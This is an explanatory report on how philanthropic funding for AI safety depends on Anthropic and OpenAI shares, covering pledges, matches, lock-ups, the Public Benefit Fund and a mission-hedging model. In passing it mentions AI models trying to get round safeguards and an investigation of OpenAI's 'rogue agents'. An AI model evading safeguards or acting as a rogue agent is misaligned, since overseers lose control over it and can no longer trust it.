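# AI safety funding held in AI company shares: how it rises and falls with the industry

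## Who pays for AI safety work, and the terms needed to follow the money

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence under human control and prevent it from causing severe harm. Philanthropists pay for much of the work done outside AI companies. A growing part of what they have pledged is stock in the companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. These pledges rise and fall in value with the price of the stock, so the budgets of people who study the dangers of AI come to depend partly on how much AI companies are worth.

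*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) describes the aim of AI safety as keeping AI systems aligned with human goals and preventing catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. It separates the field from AI ethics, whose researchers concentrate more on bias, transparency and inequality. AI safety has been close to the AI industry almost from the start. One of its first organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in 2000 and turned to the risks of AI in 2005, funded by a small group of private donors. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. So at least one large donor to AI safety owned AI company shares years before Anthropic existed.

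AI safety work today includes experiments on models, data collection, policy research and training new researchers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, develops safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get round them. Epoch AI publishes data on the pace of AI progress. MATS, a training programme, reports that over 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety and security, many of them at AI companies or in government institutes.

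That last detail shows how the field's three payers (philanthropists, AI companies and governments) overlap, since donors train people whom the other two then employ. The companies can outbid everyone for these people, and Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some of the people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company. Governments pay for safety work through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Company spending is the hardest to estimate because safety salaries and computing are part of general research budgets. The totals people quote for the field usually count only philanthropy.

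### How much philanthropists give

The most useful itemised count is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of eleven funders from mid-2026. Its figures, in millions of dollars, are these:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 400 | 1,000 | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures |
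| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Donors whom Longview advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its own capital; an early investor in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Six smaller funders together | about 30 | about 50 | Various |
| Sum of the rows | about 550 | about 1,800 | |

Many entries are the compiler's best guesses, and some money appears twice, because funders on the list sometimes give through one another. Longview's figure for 2026 is double what it had moved by June. The OpenAI Foundation's is extrapolated from the $130 million of grants announced so far, under a plan to give $1 billion to all causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entry for 2025 looks slightly high, because *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that about 86% of its roughly $34 million went to AI, or about $29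 million. Some commitments also cover more than one year. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, so a jump in commitments overstates the jump in what charities can spend that year.

Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is lower than the bulletin's. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that grantmaking put its AI safety commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone came to $352 million. Coefficient supplied about 70% of the 2025 total on either figure.

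Good Ventures' share is harder to estimate, because Coefficient also directs other donors' money. In 2025 Coefficient directed at least $1 billion across all its causes, of which over $200 million came from other donors. If those donors also supplied about a fifth of its AI safety funding, Good Ventures provided roughly 55% of the field's philanthropy that year. If they gave only to other causes, it provided roughly 70%. The upper half of that range seems more likely, since Coefficient's best-known outside fundraising has been for global health.

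One published comparison points to a lower share. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, of which Coefficient's $168 million in commitments would be between a fifth and two fifths. Coefficient did not itemise its estimate, so the bulletin's count is probably the safer basis. But the bulletin may miss people who give privately, so 70% is best read as a share of known funders' giving.

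### How the donors came by their stakes

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and he and his wife, Tuna, set up Good Ventures in 2011 to give their fortune away. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, that fortune has paid for the vast majority of Coefficient's giving since 2014. The largest stream of AI safety money therefore currently comes from a Facebook fortune, not from Anthropic or OpenAI. That fortune is still tied to AI, because Facebook's parent, Meta, now has its own AI laboratory, and whatever the couple still hold in Meta carries some of the same risk. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. An Associated Press story of November 2026, carried by KSL, reported that the couple moved this stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

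Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, led that first round. Anthropic (2021) announced that it raised $124 million, and NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives the company's valuation at the time as about $461 million. People familiar with the investment told CNBC that Tallinn had not expected to make money on it. The size of his stake is not public, though reports put his possible gains in the tens of billions of dollars.

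Tallinn also joined the second round, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic. According to Anthropic's announcement, the round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX later collapsed.

Anthropic's seven founders got their shares by starting the company, and its staff, now about 5,300 people, receive shares as part of their pay. The founders have promised 80% of their holdings to charity, an amount worth $112 billion at the November 2026 listing price. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and took its present form in a 2025 split.

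None of these holdings is reserved for AI safety. Coefficient works on about a dozen causes, including global health and farm animals. The OpenAI Foundation's AI programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. According to the US Treasury Secretary, one Anthropic founder plans to give to a savings scheme for children.

### From a share to a grant

Suppose an engineer joins Anthropic and receives 4,000 shares as part of her pay. The shares are *equity*, or part ownership of a company, so their value rises and falls with the company's. At $83 a share, Anthropic's offering price when it listed on 19 November 2026, hers are worth $332,000. At $60 they would be worth $240,000.

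The company's *valuation* is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Anthropic's was about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. A "fully diluted" valuation also counts shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. The valuation has risen more than 3,000-fold since Tallinn's first investment, but the price of his shares has risen by less because the company has issued many new shares.

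The engineer's 4,000 shares *vest*, which means they become hers in stages. If 1,000 vest each year and she leaves after two years, she keeps 2,000.

Owning the shares does not mean she can sell them. While Anthropic was private, she had to wait for a tender offer, an organised chance for staff to sell at a set price. The one that opened in February 2026 covered up to $6 billion of shares. After the listing, a *lock-up* stops insiders from selling some or all of their shares for a set period. According to KSL, many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. Shares she pledged on the day of the listing could not pay a researcher's salary that Christmas.

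Once the shares are free, she might put 1,000 of them into a *donor-advised fund*, a type of charitable account. The account legally owns what she puts in, and she recommends when and to whom it pays out. Anthropic works with Daffy, which provides such accounts. She could take her tax deduction in 2027 and recommend the first grant in 2030. If the account keeps the shares until then, the size of that grant will depend on Anthropic's share price in 2030.

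*Correlation* measures how closely two amounts move together. A correlation of 1 means they move together exactly, and 0 means they have no relation. The engineer's gifts have a correlation close to 1 with those of a colleague who holds the same shares, and close to 0 with those of a dairy farmer. When many funders' holdings depend on the same thing, the funders have *correlated exposure*.

The *marginal value of money* is the good done by one more dollar, given the state of the world and what others already spend. In 2019, Coefficient made its first grant, of $250,000, to what became MATS, which was then some students' side project. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and another $250,000 would probably change much less.

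The value also depends on who gives. Coefficient Giving told prospective donors in 2025 that it could typically point them to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal dollar in AI safety, partly because some policy groups need backers other than Good Ventures. Coefficient was recruiting donors when it made that claim, so the multiple may be too high, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

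### Ten donors and one share price

Suppose two charities each expect $10 million a year from ten donors. Each donor gives in proportion to the value of their shares, which are equally likely to be up or down by half in any year, so a donor gives either $1.5 million or $0.5 million.

Charity A's donors made their money in ten unrelated industries. Some have a bad year while others have a good one, so the charity's income is between $8 million and $12 million in 89% of years. It falls to $5 million only if all ten industries do badly in the same year, which happens about once in a thousand years. Charity B's donors all hold shares in the same company. Charity B receives $10 million a year on average, but its income is $15 million in half of years and $5 million in the other half.

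Partial correlation matters more than one might guess. If each donor's gift has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical swing) of *s*, as a fraction of its average, and every pair of donors has correlation *ρ*, then the swing in the income from *n* donors is

*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*)

With ten donors and *s* at 50%, the swing is 16% for charity A and 50% for charity B. A correlation of only 0.3 gives 30%, nearly double charity A's figure. Adding 90 more donors with the same 0.3 correlation reduces the swing only to about 28%, because more donors average out the changes particular to each donor but not the changes they share. Actual incomes would swing less than these figures, because real donors smooth their gifts and few would halve them as soon as a share price halved.

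Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, in line with the common advice to charities to find more donors. A grantee that replaces some of its Good Ventures money with gifts from ten Anthropic employees has more donors but also depends more on one share price.

The field is not yet in charity B's position. TNW argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". On the bulletin's figures, that describes the direction better than the present. Apart from Coefficient, the three funders in the table with the clearest links to AI company shares are the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and Tallinn's fund. Together they made up about 12% of the 2025 total and about 21% of what the compiler expected for 2026. Even those percentages overstate the link somewhat,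 since Tallinn, for example, was rich before Anthropic existed. The field now depends mostly on one couple's Facebook fortune, which is also a concentrated source of funding.

How much new money there is depends on share prices, whether people keep their promises and which causes they choose. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff at roughly $370 billion in May 2026. Paying out a tenth annually would provide $37 billion a year for all causes. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) set out to estimate how much of that sum could go to AI safety in the strict sense. The largest single promise, the Anthropic founders' pledge, is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

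Vesting, lock-ups and donor-advised funds can keep the money from reaching charities for years. Coefficient Giving argues that a charity gains more from money today than from money in two years, because hiring and planning take time whatever the budget.

A donor whose gifts consist of Anthropic shares may find it harder to fund Anthropic's critics, even with the best intentions. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The accusation appears in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published by Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient.

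## How shares in AI companies become grants

The engineer with 4,000 Anthropic shares cannot turn one of them into a grant just by deciding to. Other people have to act as well, and several of them can hold up the money or stop it altogether. One of her shares would take this path:

| Step | Who decides | What can stop or shrink the money |
|---|---|---|
| Award | Anthropic's board | A smaller award, or none |
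| Vesting | Nobody, as long as she stays | She leaves before the share vests |
| Pledge | The engineer | She pledges less than the company would match |
| Gift to a donor-advised fund | The engineer | She changes her mind, or the lock-up bars the gift |
| Company match | Anthropic, under its matching plan | No gift, so no match |
| Sale | The account's provider, usually following her wishes | The lock-up, or a low share price |
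| Grant to a charity | She recommends, the provider approves | She waits, or prefers another cause |

### The pledge and the match

Anthropic's board awards staff restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares as they vest. According to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, the board approved about 91 million units after 30 June 2026, worth $5.8 billion, or roughly $64 each. New awards add to the stock that staff can pledge, so total pledges can grow even when the share price does not.

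Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The programme appeals to them because Anthropic matches their donations. For staff who joined early, the company gives three shares for each share they donate, on up to half of their equity. For staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, it gives one share for each share they donate, on up to a quarter of their equity.

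Charity receives much more under the earlier terms. Suppose the engineer joined in 2025 and pledges a quarter of her 4,000 shares, the most that Anthropic will match. She gives 1,000, Anthropic adds 1,000, and charity receives 2,000 shares, worth $166,000 at the offer price of $83. A colleague who joined in 2023 and also has 4,000 shares can give 2,000, and Anthropic adds 6,000. Charity then receives 8,000 shares, worth $664,000, which is four times as much from a gift twice as large.

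In practice the gap is probably wider, because early staff received their shares when the price was low. A $100,000 award came to about 18,000 shares at the March 2025 price of $5.61, but only about 1,400 at the $71.43 price the board set in September 2026. People hired before May 2024 very likely got their shares at even lower prices. Most of the charitable stock from staff should therefore come from people who joined when Anthropic was much smaller.

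Anthropic matches only vested shares that employees actually donate. Under the plan for newer staff, it "will donate one non-voting share for each donated share equivalent". If an employee pledges shares but leaves before they all vest, the unvested ones produce neither a donation nor a match. The company can reserve shares for matches based on pledges, but the reserve is only what it would owe if everyone donated what they pledged.

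Staff gave shares to charity in August 2026, before Anthropic went public, which is some evidence that they follow through. The company recorded a $2 billion expense for the match in the third quarter and settled it in October with about 28 million Class N shares, a non-voting type. Protos used those two numbers to work out the $71.43 valuation, and the same numbers give a range for the staff's own donations. If every donor qualified for the 3-for-1 match, staff gave about 9 million shares, worth some $670 million. If every donor was on the 1-for-1 match, they gave about 28 million, worth $2 billion.

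The matching shares' lack of votes should not lower the price a charity gets for them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its pre-listing prospectus, states that Class N shares generally convert into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Someone who buys a matched share from a donor-advised fund therefore gets the same Class A share that trades on Nasdaq.

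Anthropic funds the match with new shares instead of cash, which leaves its other shareholders owning a slightly smaller part of the company. For this reason, The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* treated the non-cash expense as a cost to investors. The shares reserved for matches amount to about 3% of the company.

### Lock-up, sale and payment

Anthropic's lock-up bars most holders from selling their shares for up to 180 days after its prospectus of 18 November 2026, which end around 17 May 2027. The restriction could end sooner, once Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, or until Anthropic reports its third-quarter results if that comes first, though some of their shares may be released after about 180 days.

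The lock-up covers gifts as well as sales, KSL reported. The engineer therefore cannot move most of her shares into a donor-advised fund yet, and the company will not add its matching shares until she does. Shares that staff donated before the listing are already in such funds, but lock-ups normally bind whoever receives the shares, so those funds probably cannot sell them yet either.

Once she can give, she will probably give the share itself instead of selling it first, so that neither she nor the account pays capital gains tax on its rise in value. Her tax deduction depends on the share's price around the day of the gift, so a later fall in price would reduce the grant but not the deduction.

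The account provider decides when to sell the shares, and many providers follow the donor's wishes. No law sets a deadline for the grant, and Canelakes notes that donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so a share can sit in an account for decades. Adam Nash, who runs the provider Daffy, told the Associated Press that people working in AI are giving now because they can already see its effects. His business gives him a reason to be optimistic, but he also sees what Daffy's customers do.

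US rules also limit whom the accounts can pay. A donor-advised fund cannot make grants to individuals, so it cannot directly fund an independent safety researcher who has no host organisation. Many providers pay only registered charities, and groups that mainly lobby usually have to find money elsewhere.

Some holders sold before the listing, in the tender offer that opened in February 2026. Protos appears to describe the same offer but dates it to April and gives a price of $25.91 a share. At that price, the $6 billion limit would have covered about 230 million shares. The sellers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, its president Daniela Amodei, and her husband Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

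New investors paid $58.90 a share in May, and the offer price in November was $83. A donor who sold 1,000 shares in the tender could have given away about $26,000 that spring. If she had kept them, they would have been worth $83,000 at the listing, but she could not have spent any of that money on grants until 2027. Which choice was better depends on how much more a charity could have done with the money in 2026 and on whether the price holds until the lock-up ends.

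### The founders' promises

The seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is larger than all the staff pledges and matches together. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding on 30 September 2026, from the amended prospectus. Each held between 241 and 245 million shares, about 1.7 billion in total. At $83 a share, those were worth $141 billion, and 80% of that is $113 billion. The Associated Press's figure of $112 billion therefore follows from the filing, and each $10 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by more than $13 billion.

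The pledge is a much less reliable source of grants than the match, because the founders can revoke it and have not yet decided when to give, how much or to whom. If a founder changed his mind, a charity that had counted on the money would have no claim on him.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to act more urgently than earlier waves of the newly rich, because they believe the technology's dangers and promise are so great.

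The founders sold some of their stock at the listing. According to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian-language report, each planned to sell just over 3.3 million shares, which would have raised about $250 million at $74 a share. If they kept to that plan, each received about $275 million at the final price of $83. The shares were about 1.4% of each founder's holding, and the pledge does not commit the proceeds to charity.

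### The $156 billion estimate

On the day of the listing, TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments could be worth about $156 billion at roughly $95 a share. That total covers the staff's pledged shares, the company's match and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a block of stock the company has set aside. It does not include the founders' pledges.

UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch put the staff's pledges at about $23 billion, which at $95 a share is about 242 million shares.

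Those two numbers fit together only if most of the reserve belongs to early staff. Suppose 84% of the 550 million matching shares, or 462 million, are for 3-for-1 pledges. Early staff must then have pledged a third of that, 154 million shares. The other 88 million matching shares are for 1-for-1 pledges, so newer staff pledged 88 million. Together that makes 242 million. Adding the fund's 846.8 million shares gives the total, here in billions of dollars at three share prices:

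| Part | Shares (millions) | At $95 | At $83 | At $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 80.4 | 70.3 | 50.8 |
| Company match | 550 | 52.3 | 45.7 | 33.0 |
| Staff pledges | 242 | 23.0 | 20.1 | 14.5 |
| Total (rounded) | 1,639 | 156 | 136 | 98 |

The total includes 1.64 billion shares, so each $10 change in the share price changes it by about $16 billion. The stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, its third day of trading. That drop reduced the total by about $39 billion, although no donor had changed their plans.

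The count of 550 million shares is based on every pledge made by the end of September becoming a gift, so it would be lower if people left early or changed their minds. Pledges made since then and pledges of future awards would add to it. It's hard to say which effect is larger. The share price is probably the bigger uncertainty over the next year or two, and after that the bigger one is probably whether people follow through on their pledges.

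The founders' pledges would add about 1.36 billion shares, for a total of about 3 billion, or about 18% of Anthropic's 16.9 billion fully diluted shares on 30 June. Reuters reported a similar proportion when Anthropic announced the fund. Sultan and Shah wrote in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that roughly 20% of the shares would go to public purposes, counting the fund and earlier pledges.

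Of the 3 billion shares, only the staff's own pledges and the company's match, about 790 million in total, fall under an arrangement in which an individual's gift obliges the company to give too. The rest depends on what Anthropic and its founders decide later.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fund in October 2026 and set it up as a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Unlike an ordinary American charity, which must use its money for charitable purposes, such a company can pay almost anyone, including private individuals. Anthropic wrote in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose this form so it could move between different types of giving, possibly including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular populations.

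The drawback of this flexibility is that the fund has no legal minimum to pay out, no announced timetable and, so far, no published rules on who chooses the recipients. Anthropic has promised more detail on governance in the coming months. Until then, it's safest to assume that Anthropic's management and board control the money, because Anthropic owns the fund. The newsletter thezvi points out, citing the prospectus, that the fund does not vote its shares, which are Class N.

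The fund began with 5% of the company, and the board may add another 2 percentage points for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. Canelakes cites TechCrunch for the baseline, the $83 offer price, so the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

The fund's 847 million shares are worth about $70 billion at $83 each. If the price rises by half to $124.50, the same shares are worth $105 billion. If the board then adds 2 percentage points to the fund's stake, the fund has 7% of the company, or about 1.19 billion shares, worth $148 billion. Together, the price rise and the added shares would more than double the fund's value.

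It's less clear when the step after that would come. If each step adds half of the original baseline, the fund would reach 9% at $166 a share and be worth about $253 billion. If each step is 50% above the one before, it would reach 9% at about $187 a share and be worth about $285 billion. Anthropic's wording fits the first reading a little better, but the company has said it will publish the exact milestones later.

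The published rule makes no adjustment when the share price falls. If the price halved to $41.50, the fund would still hold 847 million shares, worth about $35 billion. If the price instead rose to $124.50 and then returned to $83, and the fund kept the added shares, its 1.19 billion shares would be worth $98 billion, compared with $70 billion if the price had never changed.

The board can also decline to add any shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to keep the company to its public mission, chose a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. An ordinary board might hesitate to add shares because each increase reduces other investors' stakes, and Anthropic's board may be more willing. But it could reasonably refuse if it were under pressure from investors or if the company were short of cash.

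The $200 million commitment to study AI's effects on workers probably came from Anthropic itself rather than the fund. In its post on the fund, Anthropic said the company had already committed the money, and suggested that the fund might pay for "bolder approaches" to the same problem. If the money is separate, the fund has not yet announced any grant, although UA.News, summarising TechCrunch, calls the $200 million the fund's first announced commitment.

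### OpenAI's foundation and staff

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, unlike Anthropic's fund, which Anthropic owns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board and received about 26% of the shares. OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion, based on a company valuation of about $500 billion. The percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI has issued new shares to investors, but the stake's dollar value has probably risen with the company's valuation. At 26%, each $100 billion added to OpenAI's valuation adds $26 billion to the value of the foundation's stake.

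The foundation's stake can also grow in a boom. It holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that takes effect only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Anthropic's fund gets its first increase after a rise of only 50%, so it would benefit from a surge much sooner.

When it restructured, OpenAI announced that its foundation would commit $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against the risks of AI. The foundation plans to give $1 billion to all causes, which is less than 1% of its $130 billion stake. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion on $130 billion.

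To turn its shares into cash while OpenAI stays private, the foundation also has to find a private buyer or sell through a transaction that the company arranges. This requirement probably explains only a small part of the difference, because investors have been eager to buy.

OpenAI's staff have had fewer chances to give shares directly. In late 2025, the company opened a window in which they could donate stock to charity. Employees who miss a window have to wait for the company to open another, or sell shares in a tender offer and give what remains after tax.

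### How much may reach AI safety

There seems to be no public breakdown of Anthropic's pledges by cause, so any figure for AI safety is a guess, though the evidence is much better for some parts of the total than for others.

The Public Benefit Fund makes up about half of TechCrunch's estimate, and there's little sign that much of it will go to outside AI safety groups. When Anthropic announced the fund, the only problem it discussed at any length was AI's effect on jobs. It described safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside AI models) as work it keeps in-house. It has also ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying, so the fund could not pay for campaigns for AI regulation.

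Anthropic's other recent gifts are similar. It has committed $200 million to the labour market work, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million to a donor-advised fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The clearest exception is $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates for safeguards on AI, which Anthropic counts as policy spending. That gift is about 9% of the $440 million total, though four gifts are too few to establish a pattern.

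The staff's money looks more promising for AI safety. TechCrunch interviewed employees and institutions and concluded that the money would probably go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. The share count supports this a little, since on the 84% split, people hired before May 2024 account for about 78% of the staff's pledges and matches combined. Many of them joined a small company whose purpose was safety, and they're more likely than later hires to care enough about it to fund it.

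But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and charities in both areas are preparing to receive money from the same donors. GiveWell recommends charities that mostly work on global health. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to be available for such work in future. Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

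The staff pledges and the match together come to about 790 million shares. If a tenth of those went to AI safety, that tenth would be worth about $6.6 billion at $83 a share. Spread over ten years, that would be about $660 million a year, or more than a third of what the known funders of AI safety expected to give in 2026. At $60 a share, it would be about $475 million a year. If staff gave three tenths to AI safety, the yearly amount at $83 would be about $2 billion, which would more than double the field's funding on its own.

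Nobody knows whether the true figure is closer to a tenth or three tenths, and it could easily fall outside that range. The founders' money is even harder to predict. At $83 a share, a twentieth of their pledge would be worth $5.6 billion, about three times the field's expected funding for 2026. But the founders have not settled on recipients and can't sell most of their shares until late 2027.

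## Mission hedging: why a donor might want money that grows with the problem

*Mission hedging* means investing so as to have more money in scenarios where the problem is worse and a dollar does more good. It may give some AI safety donors a reason to keep their AI shares, even though a financial adviser would tell most people with a fortune in one industry to sell much of it and diversify. AI companies will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, and quick progress may also make AI more dangerous. A donor who holds AI shares would then be richest when safety work needs money most.

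The economist Brigitte Roth Tran named mission hedging and gave it its first formal model in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). She studied how much a foundation should invest in a company whose business works against the foundation's mission. Many foundations ignore the conflict and seek the best return. Others *divest*, meaning they sell the shares or refuse to buy them. Roth Tran argued that a foundation may do better by owning more of the company than an ordinary investor would. If a charity that fights lung cancer holds extra tobacco shares and smoking rises, the shares should rise too, and the charity can pay for more campaigns. If smoking falls, the charity loses money, but it also needs less.

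Roth Tran released a first version at the University of California, San Diego, in 2015. The Federal Reserve Board issued the 2017 version, and the final one, Roth Tran (2019), appeared in the *American Economic Review: Insights*. The underlying idea is older. Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1966 that a government should judge its projects partly by whether they pay off when money is most valuable. An airline acts on the same idea when it buys contracts that pay out if fuel becomes expensive.

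### When more AI shares help

Suppose a donor moves one dollar from cash into AI shares. Let *r* be the extra return, or how much more that dollar earns than it would have in cash. Let *M* be the marginal value of money, the good that one more dollar does. Both depend on how the world turns out.

In each possible outcome, the move gives her *r* more dollars, and each of them does *M* good. The move therefore adds *M* × *r*, which is a loss if *r* is negative. E[*M*·*r*] is the average of this over all the outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. *Covariance*, or Cov, measures how far two amounts rise and fall together, and by its definition E[*M*·*r*] equals E[*M*]·E[*r*] + Cov(*M*, *r*). So more AI shares help as long as

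E[*M*]·E[*r*] + Cov(*M*, *r*) > 0

E[*M*] is the average value of a dollar, which converts returns into good done. It is always positive because money is always of some use. E[*r*] is the average extra return on AI shares, which every investor cares about. Cov(*M*, *r*) is the hedging term, which is positive if the shares tend to do well when a dollar does more good than usual.

The covariance depends on how much the donor already holds. A donor with lots of AI shares is rich in a boom, and the more she has to give, the less her last dollar achieves. So although the worsening problem raises *M* in a boom, her own wealth lowers it. The effect of her wealth grows as she buys more shares, until the whole expression reaches zero and she should stop buying.

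Roth Tran derived this condition for any two assets and divided the covariance into two parts. The first comes from the share's tendency to move with the whole stock market. A charity that trains unemployed people needs the most money in a recession, so it should avoid shares that fall with the market. A charity that protects open land may want shares that rise with the market, because developers build faster when markets are high. The second part comes from movements that the market doesn't explain. Ordinary investors try to get rid of these by spreading their money, but a mission hedger wants them.

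An AI company's share price moves with both the AI industry's fortunes and the company's own, and only the industry's fortunes are likely to have much to do with danger from AI. Anthropic's share price could jump because it took customers from OpenAI, without AI becoming any more dangerous.

### Two equally likely futures

Suppose AI will either boom or go bust, with equal odds. AI shares turn each dollar into $1.80 in the boom and $0.20 in the bust, while cash stays at $1, so the shares and cash have the same average return. The donor starts with 1 unit of money. Its value is logarithmic, so each doubling adds the same amount of good. Money counts four times as much in the boom as in the bust.

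If she puts a fraction *a* of her money into AI shares, she ends up with 1 + 0.8*a* in the boom and 1 − 0.8*a* in the bust. The good she can expect to do is

½ × 4 × ln(1 + 0.8*a*) + ½ × ln(1 − 0.8*a*)

This is highest when one more dollar would do the same good in both futures, so 4/(1 + 0.8*a*) = 1/(1 − 0.8*a*), which gives *a* = 0.75. She puts 75% of her money into AI shares and ends up with 1.6 in the boom or 0.4 in the bust, so she has four times as much money in the future where money counts four times as much.

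The condition gives the same answer. If she holds no AI shares, *M* is 4 in the boom and 1 in the bust, E[*r*] is zero and the covariance is 1.2, so she should buy. If she has 75% of her money in AI shares, *M* is 2.5 in both futures and the covariance is zero, so she has no reason to buy more.

The last column below shows how much extra money, guaranteed in both futures, would do as much good as each holding:

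| Share of money in AI equity | Money in the boom | Money in the bust | Equivalent guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 25% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 18% |
| 75% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 21% |
| 100% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 16% |

A donor who stops at 50% gets most of the benefit and keeps 50% more money in the bust. Since nobody knows the true weights, it seems better to err on the low side.

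The best holding depends on the weights, even if the shares' returns stay the same. If money counts equally in both futures, the best holding is zero, because the shares only add risk. If money counts four times as much in the bust, the best holding is minus 75%, a *short position* in which the donor borrows shares and sells them so that she gains if the price falls. She would end up with 0.4 in the boom and 1.6 in the bust.

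### Why a hedge is not a bet that AI shares will do well

People often hold AI shares because they think the stock market underestimates AI. That is a claim about the shares' expected return, and if it's true, a selfish investor has just as good a reason to buy them. A mission hedger may want the shares even if she expects them to lose money.

Suppose AI shares return only 1.3 times the money invested in the boom and still 0.2 times in the bust, so that they lose a quarter of their value on average. If money counts four times as much in the boom, E[*M*]·E[*r*] is −0.625 and the covariance is 0.825 for a donor who holds no shares. The sum is positive, and her best holding is a third of her money. An investor who doesn't care about AI safety might expect the shares to return 2.0 times his money in the boom and 0.2 times in the bust, which beats cash by 10% on average. With the same logarithmic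 value of money, he should hold only 12.5% in AI shares, less than the donor, even though he expects them to do better than she does.

A hedge is supposed to lose money in some futures, so a fall in AI share prices doesn't show that it was a mistake. The hedge fails if the shares fall while the danger keeps growing, or if they rise but the extra money does little good.

*When to diversify?*, a post that the finance researcher Jonathan Harris co-wrote, puts the covariance on the same scale as ordinary returns. Dividing the condition by E[*M*] gives

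E[*r*] + Cov(*M*/E[*M*], *r*) > 0

Harris and his co-author call the second term the *mission-correlated return*. It equals the volatility of the shares, times the volatility of the good a dollar does (relative to its average), times the correlation between the two. If the volatilities are 30% and 10% a year and the correlation is 0.3, the mission-correlated return is 0.9% a year. They estimated that it could exceed 1% a year for some investments, compared with ordinary expected returns of between 0% and 15%. In the example with two futures it is 48%, because money counts four times as much in one of them and the shares either nearly double or lose most of their value.

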